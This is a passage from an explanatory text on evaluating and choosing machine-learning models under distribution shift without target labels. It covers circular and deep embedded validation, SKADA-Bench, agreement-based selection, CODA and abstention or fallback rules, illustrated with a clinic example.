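In tests on the streaming data with added missing values, this estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best across datasets, but assuming no change was slightly better for the F1 score of a loan model with missing values (an error of 2.9 points against 3.4).

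These tests assumed that the team had correctly identified the faults, and the estimates became less accurate when the researchers left some out. In the twelve-week example, the method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The decline occurred even without the added faults, and the features used for weighting did not reproduce it. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have discovered the decline more than a month later.

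### Scores for choosing between models

A team that tries several adaptation methods, each with several settings, soon has hundreds of models to choose from. Picking the one with the highest estimated accuracy favors models whose accuracy is overestimated. With so many candidates, the top-scoring model may be a mediocre one whose estimate is far too high.

*Circular validation* evaluates an adapted model without estimating its accuracy directly. The team adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target inputs. It then trains a second model on these labels, adapting from target to source, to predict the source outcomes. The score is the share of source cases whose outcomes the second model predicts correctly.

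*Deep embedded validation* comes from You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It computes importance weights from a network's features, where the two settings usually overlap more than in the raw inputs. It also corrects for unlucky samples. The average weight over the source distribution should be 1, so if a sample's average is 1.2, it contains too many heavily weighted cases. The estimated loss is

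average of wℓ + η × (average of w − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

where w is a case's weight and ℓ its loss. If the correlation between wℓ and w is 0.8, the correction removes 64% of the variance.

Both scores can fail completely. In the earlier blood-marker example, alignment matched ill source patients with healthy target patients, so the model is wrong about every target patient. Deep embedded validation still gives an error of 0%, because the features had the same distribution in both settings, which makes every weight 1 and the estimate equal to the source error. Circular validation can also give a perfect score, because the model reverses every label in the target data and a second model trained on those labels can reverse them again in the source data.

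### SKADA-Bench

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such scores work in practice. It compared 20 "shallow" adaptation methods, which do not train a deep network, on 51 pairs of source and target data, including photos, text, tables and brain signals. For each method, it used a score to choose the settings, then measured accuracy on separate target cases with the true labels.

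| Score | What it measures | Correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | Accuracy on labelled target cases | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | Recovery of source labels after a round trip | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Weighted accuracy on source cases | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Consistency on mixtures of target inputs | 0.34 |
| Deep embedded validation | Weighted accuracy using learned features | 0.06 or less |
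| Prediction entropy | Confidence on target inputs | 0.06 or less |
| Soft neighbourhood density | How clearly similar predictions group together | 0.06 or less |

Even the better scores were unreliable for individual models. When a model scored close to 1 under circular validation or importance weighting, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Deep embedded validation did poorly, but You et al. designed it for deep networks.

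The next table shows the accuracy of some of the adapted models. Linear optimal transport shifts and rescales the source features to match the target, while exact optimal transport can move each source case separately. KLIEP is one of the reweighting methods described earlier.

| Dataset | Source-only | KLIEP | CORAL | Linear transport | Exact transport | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
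| Office objects | 65% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 60% | 89% |
| Office and household objects | 56% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 51% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 54% | 62% | 64% | 61% | 96% |
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 60% | 73% | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 70% | 69% | 70% | 70% | 68% | 73% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 72% | 72% | 76% | 63% | 100% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% | 84% | 97% |
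| Brain signals | 55% | 55% | 62% | 61% | 47% | 64% |

Linear transport and CORAL had the best average ranks and never did noticeably worse than source-only training on the real datasets. Lalou and colleagues also recommend two methods that project the data onto fewer dimensions, but one of them lowered accuracy on the office and household objects from 56% to 48%. More flexible methods had both larger gains and larger losses. In simulations, exact transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the features of each class had moved, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only the class proportions had changed.

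Most reweighting methods were about as accurate as source-only training. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the source data often did not cover the target inputs, so tuning favoured nearly equal weights. In the simulated covariate shift, where the data overlapped, the classifier was flexible enough to fit both source and target data without weights. Reweighting helped much more with a linear classifier. One exception among the methods assumed that the features followed bell curves, and its accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 11%.

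These results slightly overstate how well adaptation works without target labels. For each method, the researchers used the score that gave the highest average accuracy on the real target data, and a team without labels would not know which score that was. The choice matters because some methods lost up to 10 points of accuracy when their settings were chosen using a label-free score instead of target labels.

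### Choosing by agreement

A team can judge models by how much each one agrees with the others, rather than scoring each separately. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and chest X-rays for pneumonia. For each of seven transfers between datasets, they trained nine adaptation algorithms at three strengths and saved 50 versions of each network during training, which gave 1,350 candidates per transfer.

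Their rule works as follows:

1. Within each algorithm, let each of 13 label-free scores nominate one candidate.
2. Average the probabilities of all the nominated candidates to get a reference label for each target case.
3. For each class, find the share of cases with that reference label that a candidate also assigns to the class. Average these shares over the classes.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

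| How to choose the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| True target labels | 90.8% |
| Agreement rule | 84.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all candidates | 83.0% |
| Best single score | 81.5% |
| Accuracy on source data | 80.7% |

The best single score, a variant of deep embedded validation, fell 9.3 points short of the best available model and beat source accuracy by less than a point. The agreement rule fell 6.4 points short. Averaging all the candidates, without any scores, gave half of the improvement from the agreement rule.

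Part of the gap to the best available model is due to luck. The researchers identified that model from the same target cases on which they measured its accuracy, and the best of 1,350 results on a small test set will overstate the model's accuracy. The candidates did not include a model trained only on source data, so the experiment does not show whether any of this adaptation was worthwhile.

Selecting a model by agreement works if different algorithms make different mistakes. At the clinic, if most candidates came from methods that assume covariate shift, the rule would select a model that makes the same assumption, whether or not that assumption was true.

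### Judging a transfer before adapting

Training 1,350 networks is expensive, so a team may want to compare possible source datasets and pretrained models first. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, proposed a score for this. A pretrained network turns every image into features, and the team finds the centre of each source class. For each target image, let d₁ be the distance to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The score is

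PAS = average of (d₂ − d₁) / d₂

An image at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 from two centres contributes 0.6, and an image halfway between them contributes 0. A high average means most target images clearly resemble one source class.

Across four image benchmarks, the rank correlation between the score and accuracy after adaptation was 0.88. That figure pools easy and hard benchmarks, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Within each target, the relevant comparison for a team choosing among several sources, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. The score was still much more informative than the MMD distance between source and target features.

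The score treats the nearest source class as the correct one. This failed on photos with several objects, where an image could lie close to the centre for "dog" even though its official label was another object in the scene. Diniz and colleagues tested only image classification, so the score's value for medical records or text is unknown.

### What a few labels add

A random sample of true outcomes estimates accuracy without any assumption about the shift. If the clinic follows up 200 random patients and the model is right about 144 of them, its estimated accuracy is 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 78%. A label-free estimate from a million patients can be much more precise, but it can still be wrong if its assumption about the shift is false.

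The team needs fewer labels if it chooses its question well. It would need labels for about 190 randomly chosen patients to tell an accuracy of 72% from one of 80%, with a 90% chance of being right in either case. Following up 20 patients with high readings is enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift at the clinic, as calculated earlier. But if the cause might be something else, such as a new analyser, the team should also follow up patients with low readings.

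Choosing between two models is easier still, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. If the models disagree about 10% of patients, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 useful cases. Following up 200 patients on whom the models disagree gives the team ten times as much evidence about which model is better.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to many models. Its method, CODA, first treats the models' combined prediction for each case as a provisional label. It uses these labels to roughly estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes and how likely each model is to be the best. CODA then selects the case whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, has a human label it, updates the estimates, and repeats.

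On 26 image and text problems, CODA found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the problems, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. It reduced labelling effort by over 70% compared with the best earlier method. Its provisional estimates, made before the first label, matched or beat the best label-free selection methods on 20 of the 26 problems.

CODA chooses informative cases, so a model's accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary patients. Even the best candidate model may be too inaccurate to use. A team should therefore keep part of its labelling budget for a random sample.

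Labels are also valuable for training. When both the features and the outcome rates changed, Amoukou and colleagues improved their models by 37% to 50% on average with labelled target cases, depending on the severity of the shift. Their best method without target labels improved the models by 6% to 18%, and adding extra source data with equal weights improved them by 4% to 17%.

### When to abstain or fall back

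If the team can't get labels in time, it can limit what the model decides. It may send some cases to a human, called *abstention*, or replace the model with a simpler rule until outcomes arrive. Both choices depend on the same uncertain assumptions as the accuracy estimate, so the team should compare its options under every plausible explanation of the shift:

| Accuracy at the clinic | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift (new analyser) |
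|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rule, "ill if high" | 72% | 80% | 62% |
| Simple rule, "everyone healthy" | 72% | 50% | 80% |
| Model on low readings only, doctors review the rest | 94% | 80% | 92% |

If the clinic requires at least 60% accuracy, it can keep the model in all three cases. If it requires 75%, the decision depends on the cause, and a few follow-ups are worth doing. The simple rule is more accurate only if the new analyser is the cause, and its accuracy doesn't show that it would miss every ill patient.

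Reviewing the high readings removes most of the uncertain decisions, but it sends half of the patients to a doctor. If a wrong decision costs ten times as much as a review, the clinic should review any patient for whom the chance of a wrong decision exceeds 10%. Under covariate shift, only patients with high readings exceed that threshold, but under label shift those with low readings do too, because 20% of them are ill. The clinic could start by reviewing everyone with a high reading and a random sample of the others. If far more than 6% of that sample are ill, it should review all low readings as well.

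A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain if it was trained under different conditions. It can be 94% confident that a patient is healthy when the patient's chance of illness has risen to 20%. It therefore makes sense to abstain not only when confidence is low, but also when the source data hardly cover the input or several equally good models disagree.

A fallback should not depend on whatever has failed. If the analyser is faulty, a simpler rule based on the same reading will fail too, while a rule based on symptoms may still work. The team should choose and test the fallback before deployment, while it has labelled data, because after the shift it would have to compare the model and the fallback without labels. The tests should include missing and altered inputs. Even when the inputs return to normal, the outcomes may still have changed, so the team should check a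 random sample of true outcomes before it resumes using the model.
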